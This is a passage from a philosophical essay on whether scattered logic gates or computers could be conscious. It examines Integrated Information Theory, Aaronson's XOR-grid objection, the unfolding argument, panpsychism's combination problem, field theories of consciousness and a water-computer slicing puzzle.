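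IIT's own formula is more elaborate. It adds a backward measure, of how strongly the present state points to one particular previous state, and uses the smaller of the backward and forward results. It also gives noisy systems lower scores. Most importantly, it covers every way of dividing the system, including cuts that block signals in only one direction. It uses the cut that makes the least difference, on the reasoning that a system is only as unified as its weakest point.

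Larger cuts usually do more damage, so the formula divides each cut's loss by the number of links it could affect before comparing cuts. With the two copying gates, blocking one link loses 1 bit and blocking both loses 2, which is 1 bit per link either way. The formula breaks ties by choosing the larger total loss, so the pair scores 2 on the full measure too.

One-way cuts matter when signals travel only forwards. Suppose the second gate copies the first, and the first takes its input, a 0, from outside the pair. Blocking signals from the first gate to the second loses 1 bit, but blocking signals from the second to the first loses nothing, because there are none. The smallest loss from any cut is therefore 0.

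| Two gates in state (1,0) | Chance of (0,1) with links intact | Chance with coin tosses on all links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Only the second copies the first | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| No links, chance inputs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The wired XOR circuit scores 0 for the same reason as the middle pair. OUT sends nothing back to the other three gates, so a cut that blocks its signals to them makes no difference. A row of dominoes also scores 0. Wiring gates together is therefore not enough for a positive score under IIT, even when the wiring lets them compute something they couldn't compute separately. The circuit would need at least a wire from OUT back to an earlier gate, and even that might not give it a positive score in every state.

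The simplified measure also applies to signals that don't affect the result, like the 1 that N3 sends to OUT in the XOR run. Measured forward from that state, the signal contributes nothing, but it would have contributed a full bit if N2 had been at 1.

### Which parts belong to the mind

A set of connected parts usually contains smaller connected sets, so many overlapping sets can have positive scores. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units. One pair scores 0.17, all three together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.06 by itself. The *exclusion rule* selects the pair because it scores higher than every set it overlaps. IIT calls such a set a *complex* and holds that only complexes are conscious.

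This rule addresses the worry that a brain contains billions of minds, each missing a different neuron. Its drawback, as Blackmon pointed out, is that whether a system is conscious can depend on what it is attached to. Barrett and colleagues reply that consciousness can be intrinsic in the sense that it doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, even if surrounding matter affects it. This reply removes a contradiction within the theory, but one of two exact duplicates could still be conscious while the other is not.

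The rule also implies sudden changes. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, a minimal further change would at some point split one experience into two. Chalmers thought it implausible that replacing one neuron could end a person's experience, but IIT accepts that a very small physical change can greatly affect who is conscious.

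Once the rule has picked out a complex, a separate quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much experience it has. Φ adds up the causes and effects of every group of units within the complex, along with the overlaps between them. The arrangement of the links can affect Φ far more than the number of units does. Albantakis and colleagues compare two networks of six units. One is a ring in which each unit copies the one before it, and its Φ is 7.65. The other is a lattice with more varied connections, and its Φ is 6,747.

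In IIT, consciousness also depends on what the units could have done. In a network of five units, switching one off leaves all five in the complex. Fixing that unit permanently off shrinks the complex to four, even though all the units are in the same states as when it was merely switched off. Φ is then 3.31, compared with 10.79 when the unit is on. This is why IIT implies that a replayed brain loses its experience. Anyone who thought Maudlin's strips of metal couldn't end a toothache therefore has a reason to reject IIT, however important they think integration is.

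### A grid of XOR gates

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (May 2014), Aaronson argued that it is too easy for a system to score high on integrated information. He described a system that holds a long list of numbers. At each step, it treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, an expression such as 3 + 2x + 5x², and replaces them with the polynomial's values at a series of points. For any division of the list into two parts, each part strongly affects the other. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, the system would have more integrated information than any plausible estimate for a human brain, but it would only do the kind of arithmetic that DVD players use to correct errors.

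Aaronson also noticed that the measure's formula didn't give his original system a definite score, because every division of the list tied for the weakest. He got a definite and very large score by repeating half the calculations, even though this made the system mix its numbers less.

Aaronson was using an older version of the formula, but Tononi didn't rely on this in his reply. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid of them would be enough. The grid scores well because it is hard to divide. Splitting a grid of a million gates down the middle means cutting about a thousand links, while splitting a line of a million gates means cutting only one. Aaronson estimates that the grid's score grows with the square root of the number of gates, but that a line's score stays tiny however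 long the line is.

Tononi tried to make the conscious grid more believable by asking people to look at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes many places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Tononi argued that something physical must supply this structure, and that a grid has the right connections. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, with some points between others, yet under IIT, a line of gates has no experience. He added that the experience of seeing a wall is no evidence about whether a wall is conscious.

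They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Aaronson thinks a theory of consciousness has to agree with the clear cases, just as a thermometer has to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. Tononi answered that common sense has often been wrong, and that facts about brains are a better test. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it don't report any loss of consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently.

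Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum didn't have a separate consciousness. He argued that if we can dismiss that idea as obviously implausible, we can dismiss the conscious grid too. He seems to be right. The patients' reports are good evidence that the cerebellum adds little to *their* experience, so they support the idea that a part of the brain has to be integrated with the rest to contribute to that experience. But they don't show that anything sufficiently integrated has an experience.

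Barrett and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They point out that an inactive grid never changes state, so IIT would give it only one experience, when somebody first assembled it. The experience would be of empty space, with nothing in it and no sense of time. They conclude that a high Φ doesn't by itself mean a rich conscious life. This makes it easier to accept that an inactive grid is conscious, but a single 1 among XOR gates can set off a long series of changes. An active grid would have a changing experience without doing anything that looks like thinking.

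### Unfolding a network

Other critics deny that a mind needs feedback, because a system without it can produce the same series of states. The two copying gates, for example, go from (1,0) to (0,1), back to (1,0), and then to (0,1) again. An engineer could build a row of four pairs of gates, with the first pair set to (1,0) and each gate in a later pair copying the opposite gate in the pair before. Reading along the row gives the same series, but no signal returns to an earlier gate, so the row scores 0.

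The same method can unfold any network of gates with feedback for a limited number of steps, using new gates for each step. Unfolding a brain simulation would take an enormous number of gates, but the unfolded version would give the same answers to the same questions. Tononi and Koch accept that it would do so without being conscious.

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection known as the *unfolding argument*. Scientists test theories of consciousness largely by what people say and do. If a network and its unfolded copy always behave the same way, no such test could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. Doerig and colleagues conclude that feedback can't be needed to explain the evidence. Hanson and Walker (2021), in *Formalizing falsification for theories of consciousness across computational hierarchies*, call the result a "concrete refutation" of IIT.

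Defenders reply that IIT is about what a system is, not only what it does. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three tollbooth circuits that each count eight coins and then open the gate. All three go through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their parts affect each other differently. Φ is 21.01 for one circuit and 3.64 for another. The third isn't a single complex, because one of its three units affects the others but isn't affected by them.

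Albantakis also objects that the unfolding argument leaves out first-person evidence. A healthy adult who says she sees a light can confirm this from her own experience, while an unfolded copy saying the same words would have no experience to confirm them. This explains why scientists can start from human reports. But it doesn't show them how to tell that a particular machine has no experience, so they would have to rely on the theory's success with humans.

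Another reason to doubt that feedback is essential is that each event in the unfolded row causes the next, just as in the original pair. The only difference is that the row uses a new gate wherever the pair reuses one. Someone who thinks a toothache depends on what acts on what while it lasts may not see why any gate should have to act twice.

Neither point supports the claim that the scattered gates could be conscious. The unfolded network would respond correctly to new questions, and its gates act on one another throughout the run, but the scattered gates do neither. Someone could stop requiring feedback for consciousness and still require that the gates interact.

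### What IIT implies about the computer

The computer in the original thought experiment has plenty of feedback, since its memory depends on feedback. IIT still implies that the computer probably doesn't have a toothache.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared small networks with a simple stored-program computer that simulated them. The computer reproduced each network's function completely, but not the experience IIT would assign to the network. In one case from *Only what exists can cause* (2022), four logic gates formed a single complex, while the 117-gate computer simulating them scored 0 as a whole. The computer broke up into small parts whose trivial causal structures would have been the same whatever network it simulated.

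Tononi and Koch expected something similar of a full-sized computer simulating a human brain. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so they suspected the machine would break up into many tiny complexes. They compare the simulation to a computer model of a giant star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation isn't automatically the thing it simulates, but argue that this leaves the question open. The machine has a real causal organisation of its own, and we need a theory to determine whether it is the right one for consciousness and at what level of detail to look for it.

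IIT doesn't rule out silicon minds. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its parts were physically connected much like a natural brain's. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Marshall, Findlay and colleagues say that the functions an ordinary computer performs don't make it conscious, but that it remains to be studied whether its physical causal structure could.

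If the computer does break up in this way, it had no toothache even before its gates were scattered. Scattering them would destroy only small islands of integration, such as the latches. IIT therefore agrees with computational functionalism that the scattered gates have no toothache, but for a different reason, and it disagrees that the intact computer they were supposed to match had one.

### Sand and rocks

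A heap of sand is a clear example of parts without integration. Tononi and Koch assume, for the sake of argument, that a grain has no distinguishable states and therefore no experience, and say that piling up such grains can't produce any. They quote the psychologist William James, who imagined twelve men each thinking of one word of a sentence. However closely the men stood together, James wrote, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". Each disconnected gate likewise performs its own part of the computation, and nothing combines the parts.

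The theory still attributes some experience to ordinary matter, though. Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT divides all of space and time into complexes. Most would have almost no content, and IIT's supporters call them "ontological dust". A heap of sand would then contain an immense number of minimal experiences, or things too slight to be called experiences, but the heap as a whole would experience nothing.

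A solid rock is harder to judge, because neighbouring atoms push on each other, as the gates in a grid do. IIT gives noisy interactions a lower score, so a warm rock would presumably score low, but nobody has done the calculation. Barrett and colleagues explain that the formula isn't well defined for real physical systems, including brains. It requires the probabilities of the next state to depend only on the present state, but at many levels of detail they also depend on earlier ones.

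Putnam's labels would not change a rock's score. The theory uses the level of detail at which integration is highest, and an observer can't create effects between atoms by renaming their states.

### Necessary without being sufficient

Aaronson's grid is an objection to the claim that integration is enough for consciousness, but not to the claim that consciousness needs integration. He allows that a high Φ could be one necessary condition among many. Only the claim that integration is necessary matters for excluding the scattered gates. Someone can think the conscious grid is absurd and IIT's formula is wrong, and still hold that a single experience requires parts that affect one another.

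The best evidence for this requirement comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays local or takes the same simple form everywhere. Doctors have used a measure based on this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues stress that the measure is only a stand-in for Φ, and that the results also fit weaker versions of IIT and, arguably, workspace theory.

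We also can't use these results to decide between integration and the activity view. When someone falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia, her neurons affect each other differently, but they also fire differently. Separating these changes would take something like the replay that Gidon and colleagues imagined, but then the participant's report wouldn't be evidence of what she saw.

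## Could each gate have a little experience, and could it add up?

Most people who argue about the scattered gates assume that a single gate experiences nothing. Panpsychists, who think that mind is present throughout nature, may disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, they now usually claim that the most basic kinds of matter, perhaps electrons and quarks, have some extremely simple kind of experience. They can hold this view without believing that an electron thinks or that a rock has a mind of its own.

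One argument for panpsychism is that nobody can explain how experience could come from matter that has none. We can understand how molecules that aren't liquid make up a liquid, because we can picture them sliding past each other. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that no similar explanation could show how matter without experience makes up a mind, so experience must have been there from the start. Another argument is that physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is in itself. The only matter we know in any other way is the matter of our own brains, and we know that it involves experience. Philip Goff thinks the simplest guess is that other matter does too. But this guess relies on a single sample, the brain, which is organised unlike almost anything else.

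A gate contains a huge number of electrons and is not a basic kind of matter, so a panpsychist can say that it contains traces of experience without saying that the gate itself has an experience.

Suppose, though, that each gate does have a trace of experience. A field of a billion gates then contains a billion traces, but the claim that the field as a whole has one experience needs a separate argument. If 50,000 people in a stadium have headaches, the stadium itself doesn't have a headache, and nobody in it has one that is 50,000 times as bad.

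The lucky run doesn't change the gates' traces of experience either. If a gate has a trace because of what it is made of, it had one before the cosmic rays arrived and would have one in a pocket calculator. The match with the computer's run was supposed to produce a toothache, but the match plays no role in panpsychism.

### James's hundred feelings

William James gave the classic statement of the difficulty of combining small experiences into a larger one in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would stay "shut in its own skin, windowless", with no awareness of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a completely new fact. Some law of nature might make it appear whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from the hundred feelings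 alone.

James also quotes a description of muscle that closely fits the scattered gates. Muscle fibres act together because they all pull on one tendon. If someone cut every fibre free, each could still contract as hard as before, but they would achieve nothing together. Likewise, the scattered gates keep working after losing the wires that gave them a joint effect.

James drew a stronger conclusion, that things never combine by themselves, but only in their effects on something else or for somebody who sees them as a group. A statue is one thing to a spectator, but may be just a heap of particles to an ant crawling over it. If he was right, the wired gates don't form a whole either. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, replies that few philosophers accept James's view, because most think that a molecule exists whether or not anyone observes it. The wired XOR circuit also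 responds differently from four loose gates when someone forces N1 to 0, no matter how anyone views it.

His best evidence comes from brain damage. When damage cuts the nerve paths between a man's visual centre and the rest of his cortex, he can no longer connect the written words he sees with his other ideas. If feelings could merge without those paths, the cut shouldn't have this effect. This counts against the suggestion that the traces in neighbouring gates would merge just by being close together. It doesn't settle the lucky case, because cutting the paths in a real brain also changes how the neurons on each side fire.

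James later became a panpsychist himself, so he evidently didn't regard the difficulty as fatal.

### What could join small minds together?

The philosopher William Seager named James's difficulty the *combination problem* in 1995. Chalmers divides it into three main parts. Panpsychists have to explain how small subjects could together make up one large subject, how a few simple qualities could produce all the colours, smells and pains people experience, and how small experiences could produce the structure of a human one, such as the layout of a visual scene. The problem about qualities is especially hard for gates. NAND gates are all alike, and each can only output a 0 or a 1, so even if the traces of experience in a billion of them combined, we would have no reason to expect the result to feel like a toothache.

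Goff turned the problem about subjects into an argument against the most common form of panpsychism. He imagines a creature physically identical to a person, whose particles all have experience but which has no experience as a whole. If such a creature is possible, the particles' experiences aren't enough to make a person conscious. Panpsychists can't easily dismiss this, because many of them reject materialism on the grounds that they can imagine a human body with no mind. The scattered gates take even less imagination, since we would already expect a billion separate traces of experience and no larger mind.

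The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* (2022) reviews the main proposals. One is that a law of nature produces a larger subject whenever small ones meet certain conditions. Such a law could apply to gates whose activity happens to match a conscious computer's. But the law would have to depend on how the gates compare with a computer that might be anywhere, or else list every pattern that counts as a mind. No known law of nature works like that. Chalmers reads IIT as a proposal of this general kind, but IIT's law would exclude the scattered gates.

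Seager and Mørch suggest instead that small subjects fuse into a larger one and stop existing separately. Mørch develops the idea using IIT, so her version also excludes the gates. Seager points to quantum *entanglement*, in which several particles share a single joint state. Entangled particles can be far apart, so distance alone wouldn't exclude the gates. But a lucky run gives us no reason to think their particles are entangled, and Chalmers doubts that even a brain has enough stable entanglement for this kind of fusion.

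Goff's own suggestion is *phenomenal bonding*, a special relation that joins small subjects into a larger one. This relation is hard to identify. Chalmers considers distance in space and causation, but everything is at some distance from everything else, and causes link nearly everything. If the bond passes along a chain, so that bonding A to B and B to C puts all three in one experience, the whole universe may be a single subject. If it doesn't, each bond produces its own small subject, and there is still nothing like a human mind. Bonding by distance would join the scattered gates, but it would also join them to the floor and the person watching.

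Barry Dainton and Gregory Miller propose that the bond is *co-consciousness*, the relation between two experiences that someone has together, such as hearing rain while smelling coffee. We know from our own lives that this relation exists. But calling the gates' traces co-conscious only restates the claim that there is one experience of them all, without giving a reason to believe it.

Luke Roelofs's proposal is the most favorable to the idea that the scattered gates' experiences add up. If the seat and base of a chair weigh 20 pounds each, the chair weighs 40 pounds, and its weight is just the weight of its parts. Roelofs suggests that a whole may share its parts' experiences in the same way. The field would then have all its gates' traces of experience, just as it has their mass, whether or not wires connect them. But in the same sense, a stadium of 50,000 people with headaches would have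 50,000 headaches, and sharing them doesn't by itself unify them into one experience.

Other philosophers start with a conscious universe and treat smaller minds as depending on it. They have to explain why a brain has a separate mind, and a matching run doesn't give them a reason to think a field of gates has one too.

### A field with an edge

Whatever joins experiences together must also have a limit. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) ask why human experience exists at the scale of a person rather than a single cell or a choir singing in time. If causation joins experiences, it seems to join too many, because the computer's gates affect each other but also the screen and whoever is reading it. IIT's exclusion rule is one answer, though Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that the calculations are too difficult for anyone to check where its boundaries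 would fall in a real brain.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's own answer relies on the electromagnetic field, which fills space and which electrical activity in the brain constantly changes. A field is continuous, so it seems a natural basis for a single experience. But the brain's field has no obvious edge, because it fades with distance and never quite ends. They think *topology*, the study of features that survive stretching and bending, could supply one. Squeezing the middle of a long balloon narrows it gradually, but if it pinches off, one closed surface suddenly becomes two. A field might form separate pockets in a similarly definite way.

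In *Digital Computers Will Remain Unconscious Until They Recruit Physical Fields*, an essay on the site Qualia Computing, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson argues that such a pocket could act as a unit. If it trapped energy, its whole shape would determine how it vibrated, so every part would reflect the whole. He compares this to a soap film stretched between three poles, which settles into the shortest connection between them without anyone calculating it. If brains solve problems this way, evolution had a reason to produce unified experiences.

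Gómez-Emilsson concludes that a digital computer has at most "mind dust", meaning separate scraps of experience, whatever program it runs. Even if pockets formed in a chip's electromagnetic field, they would contribute nothing to the computation, because engineers design digital chips so that each step depends only on planned local signals.

On this view, the wired computer never had a toothache, so cutting its wires can't end one. The luck is also irrelevant, because two collections of gates can match bit for bit while their fields are quite different, since only one has currents flowing between its gates. Anyone looking for a mind in either collection would need to study the shape of its field and could ignore the program.

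The theory is still a sketch. Gómez-Emilsson admits that he has no leading candidate for the feature that would form the pockets. When a reader suggested that his definition of a pocket was ill formed, he agreed that it needed much more precision. In 2025, *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, by Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, reviewed 21 field theories and found that nobody had directly tested the mechanisms those theories propose.

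There is some indirect evidence that the brain's own field affects experience. *Fields or firings?* points out that applying magnetic or electric fields to the brain can change people's experiences. If the brain's own field had no effect on how the brain works, interfering with it shouldn't matter. But the applied fields can also make neurons fire, which would explain the changes without giving the brain's own field any special role.

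Percy and colleagues describe a more direct test that Susan Pockett proposed, in which electrodes would cancel the fields around neurons without disturbing their firing. This is almost the reverse of the replay that Gidon and colleagues imagined. The subject's reports still couldn't serve as evidence, because every neuron would fire as before.

### The functionalist reply

In a discussion of *Abandoning functionalism*, a functionalist replies that if consciousness turns out to need certain causal properties, a functionalist theory can include them. If the brain's field helps to determine which neurons fire, it is part of the brain's organisation, and a good simulation has to include its effects. Percy and colleagues accept that a computer could at least approximate a field's behaviour, but they think consciousness depends on the physical field itself. The remaining dispute is therefore whether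 a single experience needs a single physical thing underlying it.

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons supports the functionalist here. Suppose each chip also reproduces the field's effects on other neurons without producing the field. The person would still describe one scene, with its colours and sounds together, even though, according to the field theorist, her experience had broken into separate fragments. She would be at least as wrong about her own mind as Joe is about his faded reds. A field theorist could accept this or doubt that such chips are possible, but neither response explains why a continuous field should have a unified experience. A reader of Gómez-Emilsson's essay similarly objected that if being an ordinary computer feels like nothing, it isn't clear why being a more powerful kind should feel like something.

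Functionalists can also question the demand for a sharp edge. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy base this demand on how experience seems from the inside. They acknowledge that the edge might be an illusion, but reply that the illusion would itself be a unified experience that needs explaining. This is a fair point about unity, but it doesn't show that the edge is sharp.

If the functionalist is right, the wires matter again, because only the connected gates have the brain simulation's organisation.

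### Slicing a computer made of water

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also devised a thought experiment about counting minds, called the *slicing problem*. It uses a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe is a 1, and an empty pipe is a 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output, while a single stream shoots past the cup and down a drain. Swapping the output and the drain makes an XOR gate. To make a NAND gate, we feed the AND gate's output into an XOR gate whose other input is always on. With enough of these gates, and a valve that acts as a clock by releasing water at regular intervals, the machine could run the toothache program.

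Each pipe and gate has the same shape from front to back, like a letter cut out of a thick board. A thin sheet can therefore slide into the machine along the direction of flow and divide every stream into a front half and a back half. Each half then carries out the entire computation, and dye added to the front never reaches the back. Pressing a button slides the sheet out, and the streams join again.

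Anyone who counts minds by counting computations must say how many toothaches there are while the sheet is in. If each separate instance of the computation has its own experience, there are two. Ten rounds of halving would then produce 1,024 toothaches from the same water, and removing the sheets would bring the number back to one.

If we count *kinds* of computation, there is still only one toothache, because both halves are doing the same thing. But suppose a stray drop makes one gate in the back half give a different output. If the slightest difference creates a second mind, that drop is enough to create one, as the sheet was before. Requiring a larger difference only delays the sudden change. If the second mind appears gradually, we have to make sense of a fraction of an experience, as Bostrom tried to do. Counting kinds also has an ugly moral consequence. If three people were suffering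 in slightly different ways, making their states identical would leave only one sufferer, so it might seem right to do this even if it made someone's pain worse.

Accepting that there are two toothaches seems the better choice, and it is less strange than it sounds. Computational functionalists already think the amount of material doesn't matter, so a constant amount of water gives them no reason to expect a constant number of minds. They can also test how many computers there are by blocking part of a stream at the front, which can disturb the back when the sheet is out but not when it is in. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy prefer a theory on which consciousness depends on something like a field's energy, because each half would then have less of it. This is an advantage only if we already think the total amount of consciousness shouldn't grow so easily.

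The puzzle is harder if the water flows so smoothly that the front and back never affect each other. An ideal sheet between them would then not change how the water moves. Like Maudlin's metal strips, it would change only what could have happened, yet it would double the number of toothaches. Someone who thinks actual interaction matters, and not unused possibilities, would have to say that there were already two toothaches before the sheet went in, and perhaps a great many, since the sheet could have gone in at any depth. This extreme case doesn't arise in real water, because its layers constantly push on each other and a real sheet stops some of that interaction.

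Slicing a computer is very different from scattering its gates. Suppose we build the four-gate XOR circuit out of water. Slicing it cuts through every gate but leaves each half with a full set of gates and connections, so both halves can still compute XOR for any inputs. Scattering leaves every gate whole but removes the connections between them.

| Four-gate circuit | Working NAND gates | Links between gates | XOR circuits |
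|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sliced lengthwise | 8, each half as thick | 8 | 2 |
| Scattered | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A functionalist can therefore say that slicing the computer doubles the toothache, while scattering its gates ends it. The halves of a sliced computer could be miles apart, because neither depends on the other. Slicing the scattered gates would produce eight thinner NAND gates but no XOR circuit.
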